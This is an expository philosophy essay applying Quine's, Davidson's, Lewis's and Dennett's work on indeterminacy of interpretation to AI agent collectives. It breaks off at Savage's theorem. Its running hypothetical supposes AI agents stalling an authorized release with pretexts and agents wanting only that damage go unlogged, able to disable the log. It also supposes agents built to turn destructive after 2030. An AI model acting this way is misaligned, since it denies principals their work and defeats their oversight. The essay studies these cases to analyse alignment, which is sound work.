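# Indeterminacy of Interpretation and Rival Goal Ascriptions to AI Collectives

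## Reading beliefs and goals from behaviour

The indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis that an agent's behaviour can fit several incompatible accounts of what it believes, wants and means, and that no objective fact settles which is right. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson developed it in the second half of the twentieth century, with human speakers in mind. It also bears on AI collectives, which are groups of AI agents whose actions depend on one another, whether or not the group is itself an agent. AI agents are programs, today mostly language models with access to tools, that carry out tasks with some independence. People ascribe beliefs and goals to these collectives, often with little evidence beyond their behaviour.

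Suppose a software company assigns six AI agents to prepare a new version of its payments program for release. One agent coordinates; the others write code, run tests and review security. The release date passes. Each time the managers ask for the go-ahead, the agents find something else to do first, such as rerunning the tests, reopening a closed ticket or asking for another security review. After three weeks, two engineers read the same logs and disagree about the reason for the delay. One thinks the group wants to block the release. The other thinks it wants to ship the program, as instructed, but wrongly believes that the new version would corrupt customers' records. Each engineer has sketched a profile of the group, that is, a complete assignment of beliefs and goals meant to explain what it does. The first is the blocking profile, and the second is the false-alarm profile.

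Both profiles include a belief as well as a goal, because neither alone predicts what the agents will do. If the agents want to block the release, they will rerun the tests only if they believe that doing so delays it. If they thought a clean result would bring the launch forward, the same goal would lead them to stop testing. Similarly, an agent that expects the new version to corrupt records will delay the release if it cares about the records, but hurry it along if it wants to damage the company.

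*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Davidson's example of a cook who adds sage to a stew. The act is intentional because the cook's desire to improve the taste and belief that sage will do so cause the cook to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Davidson meant "causes" seriously. An agent may have several reasons that would each make sense of an act, but the reason it acted on is the one that caused the act. The release agents might fear for the records and also have some goal that the launch would frustrate, so showing that the fear would justify a delay does not show that the fear caused it.

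Decision theory puts the combination into a formula. A rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *P(o|a)* is the agent's degree of belief that *o* will follow if it does *a*, and *U(o)* is the value it places on *o*. *P* represents the agent's beliefs and *U* its goals, and both are needed to rank the actions.

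### Radical interpretation

Davidson studied the hardest form of the task of finding beliefs and goals, which he named radical interpretation. An interpreter starts out knowing nothing about a speaker's language, beliefs or desires. Over many occasions, she notices that the speaker accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it isn't. Davidson also let her know which sentences the speaker holds true, but not what they mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, leaves this out when he describes her as working only from behaviour, though his description is nearly right.

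People accept a sentence partly because of what it means in their language and partly because of what they believe about the world, so an interpreter can't infer the meaning or the belief without knowing the other. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that she must work out both together.

An interpreter starts with charity, the rule that she should interpret the subject as largely rational and largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker reasons more or less logically. If the interpreter can find no consistency at all, she has nothing to interpret. Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker believes what she would believe in his position. If he says "Es regnet" when he can see rain, he presumably believes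 that it is raining, and his words probably mean that. Charity still allows the interpreter to ascribe a false belief when the mistake makes better sense of what the speaker does.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, allowed the interpreter far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, what each particle in him is doing, what causes what, and what would have happened if things had been different. From these facts she must "solve for the rest" by working out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to offer a method that anyone could follow. He left open whether the physical facts allow one solution or many.

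Lewis listed six constraints on interpreting a person, whom he called Karl, and two of them bear most directly on beliefs and desires. His rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and preferably that his actual behaviour has the highest expected utility of his options. His principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to, allowing for his history. If Karl's evidence would have misled the interpreter too, she should ascribe the mistaken belief to him.

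That allowance can support the false-alarm profile. If the testing agent once received a log full of damaged records, and nobody told the group that the log came from a faulty test machine, a sensible person in the group's position would also have thought the release unsafe. Charity about desires is less secure. Lewis pointed out that training can change someone's basic values as well as his habits of reasoning, and he advised against applying the principle strictly where it might have done so. An AI agent's training resembles the interpreter's upbringing much less than Karl's upbringing does, so the presumption that the agent wants roughly what she wants deserves less weight.

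The agents are easier to interpret than Davidson's foreign speaker in one respect, because they write in English. One of them wrote "not safe to ship" in a ticket. Under Lewis's manifestation principle, an interpreter can normally infer a subject's beliefs from what it is disposed to say, unless the subject has a special reason for deception or secrecy. A group that wanted to block the release would have such a reason. The ticket therefore supports the false-alarm profile only for someone who already doubts, on other grounds, that the group wants to block the release.

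Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who followed Quine and Davidson, described a more everyday version of interpretation, the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards something treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and want given its purposes, and expects it to act accordingly. His standard example is a chess computer. A human opponent could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but she does much better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, and she can do this without knowing how it works inside. The two engineers reading logs are in the same position, and both have taken the intentional stance towards the group without saying so.

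### Two views of what beliefs and goals are

Someone can use the intentional stance to predict a machine's behaviour and still doubt that the machine really has beliefs. Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs and goals consists in being best explained by ascribing them, so no further fact could show the best explanation to be wrong. Functionalism is the view that beliefs and goals are internal states, and that their causal roles make them the beliefs and goals they are. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state rain normally causes and which, together with a wish to stay dry, causes someone to fetch an umbrella.

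Interpretivists and functionalists usually agree about people, but they disagree about systems that behave alike and work differently inside. Suppose two chess programs make the same move in every possible position. One searches ahead and scores the positions it finds. The other looks up each move in a table that would be far too big for anyone to build. An interpretivist who goes by behaviour will say that both programs want to win. A functionalist will say that only the searching program has something that plays the role of a goal, namely the scores that steer its search.

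Lewis belongs partly to each camp. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) held that the scheme of interpretation that best satisfies the constraints is correct for that reason, which sounds like interpretivism. But he also thought that such a scheme should identify at least some attitudes with physical states, and that it should cover a whole kind of creature at once. He compared Karl with a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis counted the number as stored in a defective unit too, even if the state no longer functions as usual there, because the unit belongs to the kind. Copies of one AI model form a kind in much the same way, but it's less clear what kind a group of six agents belongs to if somebody assembled it for a single job.

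We can apply either definition to machines without deciding whether they have minds. Chalmers proposes a broader notion, the generalized propositional attitude, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. "Belief" and "goal" can have this broader sense when applied to an AI agent.

### Whether a group can want anything

Both engineers ascribe a goal to the group, and some philosophers would object that groups don't literally have goals. On the most dismissive reading, "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" is a useful metaphor but strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* raises two difficulties for this reading. Courts hold companies responsible in earnest, which seems to presuppose that the companies literally have intentions, and ascriptions to groups help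 people predict what groups do. Neither point is decisive, since false theories sometimes predict well.

On a more moderate reading, a group believes something exactly when all or most of its members do. But every member of a philosophy department may privately think that eating meat is immoral and keep quiet for fear of the reaction, and few people would then say that the department believes this. A group of politicians may also vote under pressure for a ban that none of them personally supports, and observers would probably still say that the group favours the ban.

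Christian List and Philip Pettit, and separately Deborah Tollefsen, take ascriptions of beliefs and goals to groups at face value. For them, a group agent is a group that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them. They do not posit a separate group mind. Like any other agent, the group forms a picture of its surroundings, keeps that picture fairly consistent, pursues goals in light of it, and adjusts when the surroundings change. They count a group as an agent if people can reliably explain and predict what it does by treating it as rational in this way. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including flexible pursuit of a purpose, an authorized voice and a capacity for commitment. A company with a board and a spokesman clearly has these three, but six programs might pursue a purpose quite flexibly without having a voice that speaks for all of them.

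Kirk Ludwig disputes one common reason for believing in group agents, which is that true sentences seem to mention them. Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, starts from an ambiguity in "we went to college". Two brothers can say this truly if they attended different colleges in different years, and they can also say it to mean that they went together. The "together" meaning seems to bring in a new agent, the pair. Ludwig derives both meanings from the order of two logical phrases:

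- **Separately:** for each of us, there is an event of going to college of which he is an agent.
- **Together:** there is an event of going to college of which each of us is an agent.

The brothers are the only agents in either version. Ludwig treats shared intentions similarly, with only the concepts we already use to describe what one person intends.

On this analysis, "the agents delayed the release" requires one delay and six contributors to it, but it doesn't require that anyone intended the delay. Ludwig notes that people poison the environment together without intending to. Six agents could likewise hold up a launch just because each was thorough about its own checklist, and then both engineers would be wrong about the group.

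Ludwig acknowledges that his argument covers only sentences with plural subjects, though he hopes to extend it to singular names of institutions such as "Congress" or "General Motors". It therefore doesn't yet cover "The group wants to block the release", which also has a singular subject. Moreover, refuting one argument for group agents doesn't show that no such agents exist. List, Pettit and Tollefsen rely on patterns in what groups do, and an analysis of the word "we" doesn't affect that evidence.

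Someone who sides with Ludwig can still distinguish real teamwork from coincidence. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, does so by looking at how individual intentions are connected. Two people share an intention to wash the dishes when each intends that they wash them, each intends to do so because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all this. If each insists on a different soap, their plans do not fit and they do not share the intention. For the release agents, the comparable question is whether each one's plan takes account of the others' plans.

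### AI collectives and a first definition of alignment

AI collectives vary widely in how closely they resemble a group agent. In the release team, a coordinator receives the assignment, divides it among subagents and decides what to do with their results, so the group's goals may be little more than the coordinator's. Agents can also form a market, in which they bid for jobs or sell services to one another and each pursues its own payoff. A release could stall in such a market because agents earn more by finding faults than by closing them, even though none of them has a goal concerning the release. Or the agents may have separate assignments and share a message board. One agent's warning about damaged records can then guide the rest for weeks, like a belief that the whole group holds, with nobody in charge of correcting it.

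People ask about the beliefs and goals of these collectives largely because they want to know whether they are aligned. On a first definition, a collective is aligned if its goals fit what its principals, the people it acts for, want. The company's managers want the new version out soon and the records intact. The collective is misaligned if the blocking profile is correct, but if the false-alarm profile is correct, it has the goals the managers gave it and is mistaken about the facts.

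For the same reason, Chalmers insists that AI safety needs to know both a system's goals and its model of the world, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The distinction also affects what the managers should do. Good evidence that the records are safe should end the delay if the collective mistakenly believes they are at risk, but a collective that wants to block the release could accept the evidence and look for another pretext. Since the definition of misalignment concerns goals, three weeks of delay do not by themselves make the collective misaligned, and judging whether it is seems to require a profile of its beliefs and goals first.

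## Indeterminacy, underdetermination and ignorance

The engineers who disagree about the release team may lack data that already exist. Suppose the legal department emailed the coordinating agent to ask it to hold the release, and neither engineer has read the email. The email explains the delay, and the engineers are ignorant of this explanation. They would still be ignorant of it if the company had deleted the mailbox and nobody could recover the message, because losing the evidence doesn't change why the agents waited.

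Alternatively, the engineers may have read everything on file and found that the blocking profile and the false-alarm profile both fit. Nobody has yet given the agents proof that the new version leaves the records intact, so nobody knows how they would react. This is a case of underdetermination, because the evidence gathered so far fits more than one profile but further evidence might decide between them. Searching the archive again won't help, so the engineers have to produce new evidence.

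As an example of indeterminacy, suppose the agents start tagging a build "amber" exactly when it has gone a day without a full test run, and they refuse to release amber builds. One engineer takes "amber" to mean "not tested in the last day". On her reading, the agents are right about every build they tag, and they follow a strict rule about testing. The other engineer takes it to mean "likely to damage records". On his reading, the agents want to protect the records and falsely believe that a day without tests makes a build dangerous. Now suppose both engineers knew how the agents would react in every circumstance anyone could arrange, and each could make their reading fit all of this evidence by reinterpreting the agents' other words. If no further fact made either reading correct, what the agents believe about amber builds would be indeterminate.

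The last condition is essential because a fact might exist that no evidence could reveal. Byrne remarks in *Interpretivism* that Quine's argument would be unaffected if the translator were God. God knows everything, so if God couldn't pick out the correct translation, there is no correct translation.

### Quine's argument from translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a native says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether he assents or dissents. In this way she learns the sentence's stimulus meaning, which Quine defines as the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt him to dissent. This definition covers situations that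 never arise, so nobody can complain that Quine stopped the investigation too early.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. There is nothing to what a speaker means beyond his dispositions to respond verbally in observable circumstances.
2. These dispositions fix the stimulus meaning of the whole sentence "Gavagai", which matches that of "Lo, a rabbit".
3. They do not fix what the word "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a stage of a rabbit (a brief slice of its life). A speaker would assent and dissent on the same occasions whichever of these his word applied to.
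4. Further questions don't break the tie, because the linguist has to translate the questions too, and she can translate them to suit any of the candidates.
5. Linguists could therefore write rival translation manuals, each with a full dictionary and grammar, that fit all the speaker's dispositions and still give incompatible translations of many sentences.
6. If rival manuals fit all the relevant facts equally well, no fact makes one of them correct.

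An obvious objection to the fourth step is that the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that a gavagai is a whole rabbit, since an ear and a foot are different parts, but only if the native phrase in her question means "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts will also say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed this objection further, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard held that a translator can always find another adjustment, however unnatural.

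Quine accepted that a working linguist would choose "rabbit" without hesitating. Short words are more likely to stand for conspicuous whole animals than for parts of them, and the choice makes conversation easier. He thought these were good reasons to prefer a manual, but denied that they reveal a fact about the native. He also never produced two complete rival manuals. He explained that doing so for a known language would require someone to translate it all over again without the usual hints. That's a reasonable excuse, but it leaves the fifth step supported only by a sketch of how the adjustments would go.

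### The permutation argument

We can show that rival interpretations of reference exist by constructing them with a simple method. Suppose a world contains only two servers, one in Oslo and one in Lima. The Oslo server is running and monitors the Lima server, which is switched off. People call the Oslo server "Ash" and the Lima server "Birch".

A rival interpretation exchanges the two names, so that "Ash" refers to the Lima server and "Birch" to the Oslo server. By itself this would turn "Ash is running" into a falsehood. The rival therefore changes the predicate too, and lets "is running" apply to a server when its partner, the other server, is running. It treats "monitors" similarly. The changes cancel out:

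| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Rival interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ash is running" | The Oslo server is running | The Lima server's partner is running | True |
| "Birch is running" | The Lima server is running | The Oslo server's partner is running | False |
| "Ash monitors Birch" | The Oslo server monitors the Lima server | The Lima server's partner monitors the Oslo server's partner | True |

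The two interpretations would still match if the facts changed. For example, if the Oslo server shut down, "Ash is running" would become false on both, because both make its truth depend on that server.

More generally, let *π* be any one-to-one rearrangement of the objects in the world. If the usual interpretation *I* assigns an object *I(n)* to each name *n* and a set of objects *I(F)* to each predicate *F*, the rival *I′* assigns:

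$$I'(n)=\pi(I(n)),\qquad I'(F)=\{\pi(x):x\in I(F)\}$$

The object *I′(n)* belongs to the set *I′(F)* exactly when *I(n)* belongs to *I(F)*, so "*n* is *F*" keeps its truth value. Sentences with "some" and "all" also keep theirs, because *π* maps exactly one object to each object. Not counting the arrangement that leaves everything in place, two objects allow one rearrangement and ten allow 3,628,799. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

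The recipe shows only that rivals exist. Quine and Davidson need a further premise to conclude that no fact settles what words refer to. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, identifies this premise as the belief that only the use of language, understood behaviouristically, determines reference. A critic can reject that premise without disputing the mathematics, for instance by arguing that "Ash" refers to the Oslo server because a technician gave that machine the name and others picked it up from her.

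### Davidson's comparison with temperature

Davidson extended indeterminacy from words to beliefs. Since an interpreter works out meanings and beliefs together, she can sometimes choose whether to treat a difference between the speaker and herself as one of meaning or of belief. His example is someone who often applies "blue" to things most people call green, such as emeralds. The interpreter can take the speaker's "blue" to mean green and ascribe the true belief that emeralds are green, or take it to mean blue and ascribe the false belief that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that no fact settles which reading is correct, provided the interpreter sticks to her choice. The emerald case goes further than the permutation argument, because what the speaker says is true on one reading and false on the other. The dispute over "amber" has the same structure.

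He made a similar point about desires. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three outcomes, then −17, −2 and 13 capture it equally well. Multiplying each number in the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second. On the original scale, an even chance of the worst and best outcomes is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the middle outcome for certain. On the new scale it is worth (−17 + 13)/2 = −2, which again equals the middle outcome. The same conversion applies to every option's expected utility, so the person ranks the options in the same order and makes the same choices.

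Davidson compared rival schemes of interpretation to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and both numbers describe the same temperature. In his view, a person's beliefs and meanings are as real as temperature, and rival schemes are different ways of describing the same facts about them. Quine, by contrast, had concluded that there are no such facts about meaning.

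The comparison fits the desire numbers perfectly, since a formula converts one set into the other. It fits the emerald case less well, because the conversion has to change the meaning of "blue" and the belief about emeralds at the same time. An optician deciding whether to test the speaker's eyes will also want to know whether the speaker sees the wrong colour or just uses an odd word. If a colour-matching test could answer that, the case was only underdetermined. If no possible test could, Davidson would say there was nothing left for the optician to find out.

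### Dennett's two interpreters

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett accepted indeterminacy but called the temperature comparison flawed. He thought rival interpretations could differ in substance, and gave the example of Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires. But each has simplified her behaviour differently to make it manageable, so they disagree on some details and sometimes make different predictions. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

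Suppose each of them makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 90 and are right about 84 of those. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right about 5, so each gets 89 right in total. Each dismisses his own misses as noise, the small irregularities that any useful simplification leaves out, but they don't count all the same events as noise.

Dennett denied that Ella's suicide would show that Brown had understood her better than Jones. Jones can treat his failure to predict it as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and Jones's excuse is no more arbitrary than Brown's. Dennett compared their success over the long run, where the two may tie. He added that there may be no pattern in their successes that would let either of them improve. Without that condition the tie would be unstable, because if Brown were always right about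 grave decisions and Jones about meals, a third interpreter could combine their methods and do better than both.

Dennett's claim is stronger than Davidson's because Brown and Jones disagree over what Ella will do. Any forecast in Fahrenheit can be converted into Celsius, so two forecasters who differ only in scale have nothing to bet on, whereas Brown and Jones can bet against each other and one of them will lose. Even so, Dennett held that no deeper fact makes one of the interpretations a description of Ella's real beliefs. He thought both pick out real patterns in her behaviour, and that an observer has to choose between them on practical grounds.

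He thought that some interpretations fail because they need a string of excuses. Suppose Ella fires a gun at herself and an interpreter insists that she didn't mean to. The interpreter may have to say that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent some fantasy to explain why she thought so.

A sceptic will reply that somebody who watched Ella's brain just before the shot would see that Brown was right. Dennett granted this, and also that enough detail might have revealed the outcome much earlier. But anyone who predicts from such details has stopped interpreting Ella as a rational agent and is treating her as a mechanism. This answer will satisfy an interpretivist more than a functionalist. Fodor, for example, took beliefs to be brain structures written in a language of thought, and on his view the details might show which beliefs Ella really had. Dennett held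 that his kind of indeterminacy is stable only if Fodor is wrong.

An interpretivist also has to decide what to report when two interpretations tie. Byrne shows the problem with letting each observer pick by imagining two physically identical people in identical surroundings. If an ideal interpreter could say that one holds a certain belief and the other doesn't, the two people would differ in belief without differing physically. Byrne concludes that the interpreter should describe both as indeterminately holding the belief. Likewise, if the evidence really does leave the two interpretations tied, the engineers should say that it is indeterminate whether the agents believe amber builds are dangerous, and neither engineer would be entitled to report a preferred reading as the truth.

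### Harmless and harmful rivalry

Rivalry between profiles is harmless when they differ only in notation, as they do when names are permuted or desires are rescaled. Suppose that in one profile the agents want the Oslo server to keep running, and in another they want the Lima server's partner to keep running. Any outcome that satisfies one goal satisfies the other, and the agents will act the same way under either description, so the managers can use whichever is more convenient.

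Rivalry matters when the profiles make different predictions about what the subject would do next. Brown and Jones disagree in this way. Ella's friends would have to decide whether to stay with her that night, so they could not treat the difference as one of wording.

The choice between profiles also matters when they predict the same acts but disagree about what would satisfy the goal. The release agents might want no customer's record to be damaged, or they might want no damage to be reported in the log. As long as the log is their only source of information about damage and they can't interfere with it, the two goals may lead to identical behaviour. But if a fault damages a thousand records and the damage isn't logged, only the second goal is satisfied. The managers wanted safe records, so they have good reason to care which goal the agents have. Giving the agents a way to switch off the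 log might separate the two profiles. If it did, the earlier evidence had only underdetermined the choice, so rivalry between profiles can be harmful even without indeterminacy.

Dennett mentions a related case in which two people agree exactly about how a machine will behave but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thought the question of which kind of machine it really was had no answer. Such a disagreement can do harm when somebody relies on the machine, because people who disagree about its errors also disagree about what it is supposed to do.

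Indeterminacies like Quine's "gavagai" are mostly harmless. The same dinner would satisfy a hunter who wants a whole rabbit in the pot and one who wants an undetached rabbit part in it. Someone could therefore accept Quine's whole argument about words and still think that an agent's important goals are perfectly determinate. To extend indeterminacy to those goals, they would need rival profiles that differ over outcomes or acts, and the permutation recipe doesn't supply any.

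### Searle's appeal to the first person

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, objected that people know what they mean. When I say "rabbit", I know I'm talking about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts, and I don't learn this by watching my own behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock make the same kind of objection. The objection arises because Quine's argument applies to one's own language as much as to a foreign one, and so implies that no fact settles what either the native or the linguist means.

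A Quinean can answer that the sentence "I mean rabbits" contains the word "rabbits", and a rival manual will reinterpret that word along with the others. This shows that a speaker can't settle the matter for an observer by announcing what he means. But Searle's objection requires only that speakers know what they mean. If they do, there is more to meaning than dispositions to respond, and the first premise of Quine's argument is false. The dispute is then about whether speakers know a further fact about what they mean or are just at ease with their own words.

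The objection is much weaker for a group. It depends on a subject who knows first-hand what he means, and philosophers who believe in group agents, such as List and Pettit, do not posit a separate group mind with that knowledge. Each member might know what it means itself, but a group's goal can differ from its members' goals. Suppose the coordinating agent writes, "We are holding the release to protect the records." Even if it knows its own reasons, it may be mistaken about why the other five keep finding more work.

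When a board instructs its chairman to announce that the company will close a factory, the announcement commits the company and so helps to make the intention the company's own, which an observer's report can't do. In such cases the group has some special authority over what it intends, but this authority comes from rules about who may speak for the company and has nothing to do with inner awareness. It therefore doesn't support Searle's argument, and the managers of the release team can claim it only if they have given the coordinator a similar role.

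### Lewis on natural contents

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used a more technical relative of the permutation argument to claim that even an ideal theory of the world would not fix what its terms refer to. Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit the way people use a word, the correct one assigns it the most natural property.

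The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and we consider it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we consider it afterwards. Before that date, everything people have called "green" is also grue, so their usage fits both properties. Lewis held that they nevertheless meant green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. He took this resemblance to be a feature of the world rather than of our vocabulary. The same reasoning favours rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, and running servers over servers with running partners.

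Putnam would reply to any added constraint that the words stating it can be reinterpreted too, "natural" as freely as "rabbit". A defender of Lewis can respond that the constraint consists of the real similarities among things, not the word "natural", and that those similarities stay the same however anyone reinterprets the sentence that describes them. I think this response is available only to someone who already accepts that the world contains such similarities, which is a large part of what Putnam disputed.

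Naturalness rules out some harmful rivals. Suppose that on one profile the agents want the records to stay safe, and on another they want the records safe until 2030 and destroyed from then on. Both profiles may fit everything the agents do before 2030, but the first goal is far more natural. This is only a presumption, since an engineer who had deliberately built the agents to change course in 2030 would have good reason to prefer the second profile. Naturalness helps less with the engineers' actual dispute, because blocking a release and protecting records are both ordinary goals, and neither is patched together like grue.

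Millhouse (2021) replaces naturalness with a measure of simplicity. On his proposal, a physical system fits a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation that links them. This account is more realist than Dennett's, because a contrived interpretation needs a longer program. But two interpretations could still have equally short programs, and a program's length depends partly on the programming language.

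Lewis doubted that radical indeterminacy would survive all his constraints on interpretation. If two radically different schemes had met every constraint perfectly, he would have concluded that his list of constraints was incomplete. That policy is reasonable for someone confident that people have determinate beliefs, but it gives no independent reason for the same confidence about a group of six programs.

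### Whether indeterminacy is only underdetermination

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found nothing special about translation. Any body of data fits more than one theory, in physics as well as in linguistics, yet physicists don't conclude there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

Quine used a second argument to explain it. Suppose that two theories of physics, A and B, imply the same observations but disagree about what lies behind them. A linguist who accepts A as the full account of nature then translates the natives' physics. Their observation sentences match hers, but those sentences fit B as well as A, so she can translate the natives as believing either theory. What they believe is still open even though she has accepted A's account of the physical facts. By contrast, once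 a physicist knows the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules, the gas's temperature is settled. Quine concluded that translation has an indeterminacy of its own, which remains even when all the physical facts are fixed.

Robert Kirk found a dilemma in this argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Quine assumes that a translation is correct as long as it matches observation sentences, he has already reached indeterminacy and doesn't need the rival theories of physics. If he doesn't assume this, some other fact might show which theory the natives believe, and his conclusion doesn't follow.

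The same difficulty appears when one asks which physical facts Quine had in mind. If only behaviour counts, Chomsky can ask why linguists may not posit hidden states when physicists may. If facts about the brain count too, Quine has to show that they also leave translation open, and his rabbit example concerned only speech. It isn't enough for a Quinean to point out that nobody can read a meaning off a description of neurons. People couldn't read temperatures off descriptions of molecules either until they had the right theory, yet the molecules fixed the temperature all along. Chomsky's charge therefore doesn't refute Quine's distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy, but Quine's claim that translation is indeterminate remains unproved.

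Indeterminacy may also come in degrees. Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that it does in one interesting sense, and he suspects that the degree is not very high. The engineers cannot claim any degree of it, because their three weeks of logs show only a small fraction of what the agents would do in other circumstances. Until they have an argument that no evidence could decide between their profiles, they should treat the choice as underdetermined and keep looking for evidence.

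## How beliefs and goals trade off

The permutation argument produces harmless rival profiles by exchanging names. Decision theory offers another way to construct rivals, and these can differ on how likely an event is and how much an agent cares about it.

Suppose an AI agent runs the payments company's servers and decides each week how to spend a small budget. The week may or may not bring an outage. Nothing the agent buys changes the chance of an outage, but it does change what the company earns in each case. The formula for expected utility can then run over these two states instead of over outcomes:

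$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *p(s)* is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and *u(a,s)* is the value it places on doing *a* in that state. An interpreter who would rather ascribe some other probabilities *q* can do so, provided *q* has the same support as *p*, which means that both give a positive probability to exactly the same states. She only has to adjust the values to compensate:

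$$u'(a,s)=u(a,s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

When she calculates the new expected utility, *q* cancels:

$$\sum_{s} q(s)\,u'(a,s)=\sum_{s} q(s)\,u(a,s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Each act's score stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices under either description. For example, if the interpreter makes an outage five times as probable, she makes everything that happens in an outage matter one fifth as much. She can pick from infinitely many *q*.

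### An agent that prepares for outages

Let *x* be what the company earns in a week with an outage, in thousands of dollars, and *y* what it earns in a week without one. On Profile A, the agent gives an outage a probability of 0.1 and counts money earned during an outage nine times over. On Profile B, it gives an outage a probability of 0.5 and counts all money equally. The scores are:

$$A:\;0.1\times 9x+0.9\times y=0.9x+0.9y\qquad\qquad B:\;0.5x+0.5y$$

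The score on A is always 1.8 times the score on B. That factor is a change of scale, like the one Davidson applied to desires, and it doesn't affect the ranking:

| How the agent spends the budget | Earnings in an outage (*x*) | Earnings otherwise (*y*) | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server | 8 | 3 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Some of each | 5 | 5.5 | 9.45 | 5.25 |
| Advertising | 1 | 9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

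Asking the agent to bet won't distinguish the two profiles either. Suppose the managers let it choose between receiving a thousand dollars if there is an outage and receiving a thousand dollars if there isn't. It will be indifferent on both profiles, because the two bets score 0.9 each on A and 0.5 each on B.

The profiles differ in substance. If outages happen in one week out of ten, then under A the agent is right about how often they happen but strongly prefers money earned during outages. Under B it has ordinary values but badly overestimates the chance of an outage. The managers would want to correct its priorities if A is true and its information if B is true. The engineers' dispute about the release team has the same form.

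One might expect new evidence to separate the profiles, since they start from such different probabilities. Suppose a monitor gives a warning before 80% of the weeks with an outage and 20% of the weeks without one, and this week it gives a warning. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an outage rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, on A. On B it rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The new scores are:

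$$A:\;0.31\times 9x+0.69\times y\approx 2.77x+0.69y\qquad\qquad B:\;0.8x+0.2y$$

On both profiles, money earned in an outage now counts four times as much as other money, so the rankings still agree. They would agree with other numbers too, because updating on the warning multiplies the weight of each state by the chance of a warning in that state, which is the same on both profiles. Bayes' rule then divides every weight by the overall probability of a warning. That probability differs between the profiles, but within each profile it is the same for every act, so it doesn't change their order.

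The agent would pay the same price for the monitor on A and on B. On B, its best choice without the monitor is the backup server, which scores 5.5. With the monitor, it buys the server after a warning (7.0) and advertising otherwise (7.4). Each happens half the time, so its expected score is 7.2, a gain of 1.7, and it will pay up to 1,700 dollars for the monitor. On A, the gain and the score lost by paying the fee are both 1.8 times as large, so the limit is the same.

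The two profiles match only if both ascribe the same view of what the evidence indicates. Suppose the managers show the agent ten years of records with an outage in one week out of ten. A sensible agent with B's ordinary values would lower its estimate to about 0.1 and switch to advertising, whereas an agent with Profile A would carry on as before. If the agent does carry on, an interpreter can keep Profile B by supposing that it has read the records and still thinks an outage is as likely as not. The formula allows this, but the principle of charity counts against it, because the agent would be ignoring plain evidence. The formula may therefore guarantee a rival profile that includes beliefs no charitable interpreter would ascribe.

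### What Savage's theorem takes for granted

A theorem by the American statistician Leonard Savage seems to rule out such rival ascriptions. Savage defined judgments of probability in terms of preferences. Roughly, someone finds rain more probable than snow if she would rather have a good prize depend on rain than on snow. He then listed six axioms about preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them can be described as maximizing expected utility with a single probability function.

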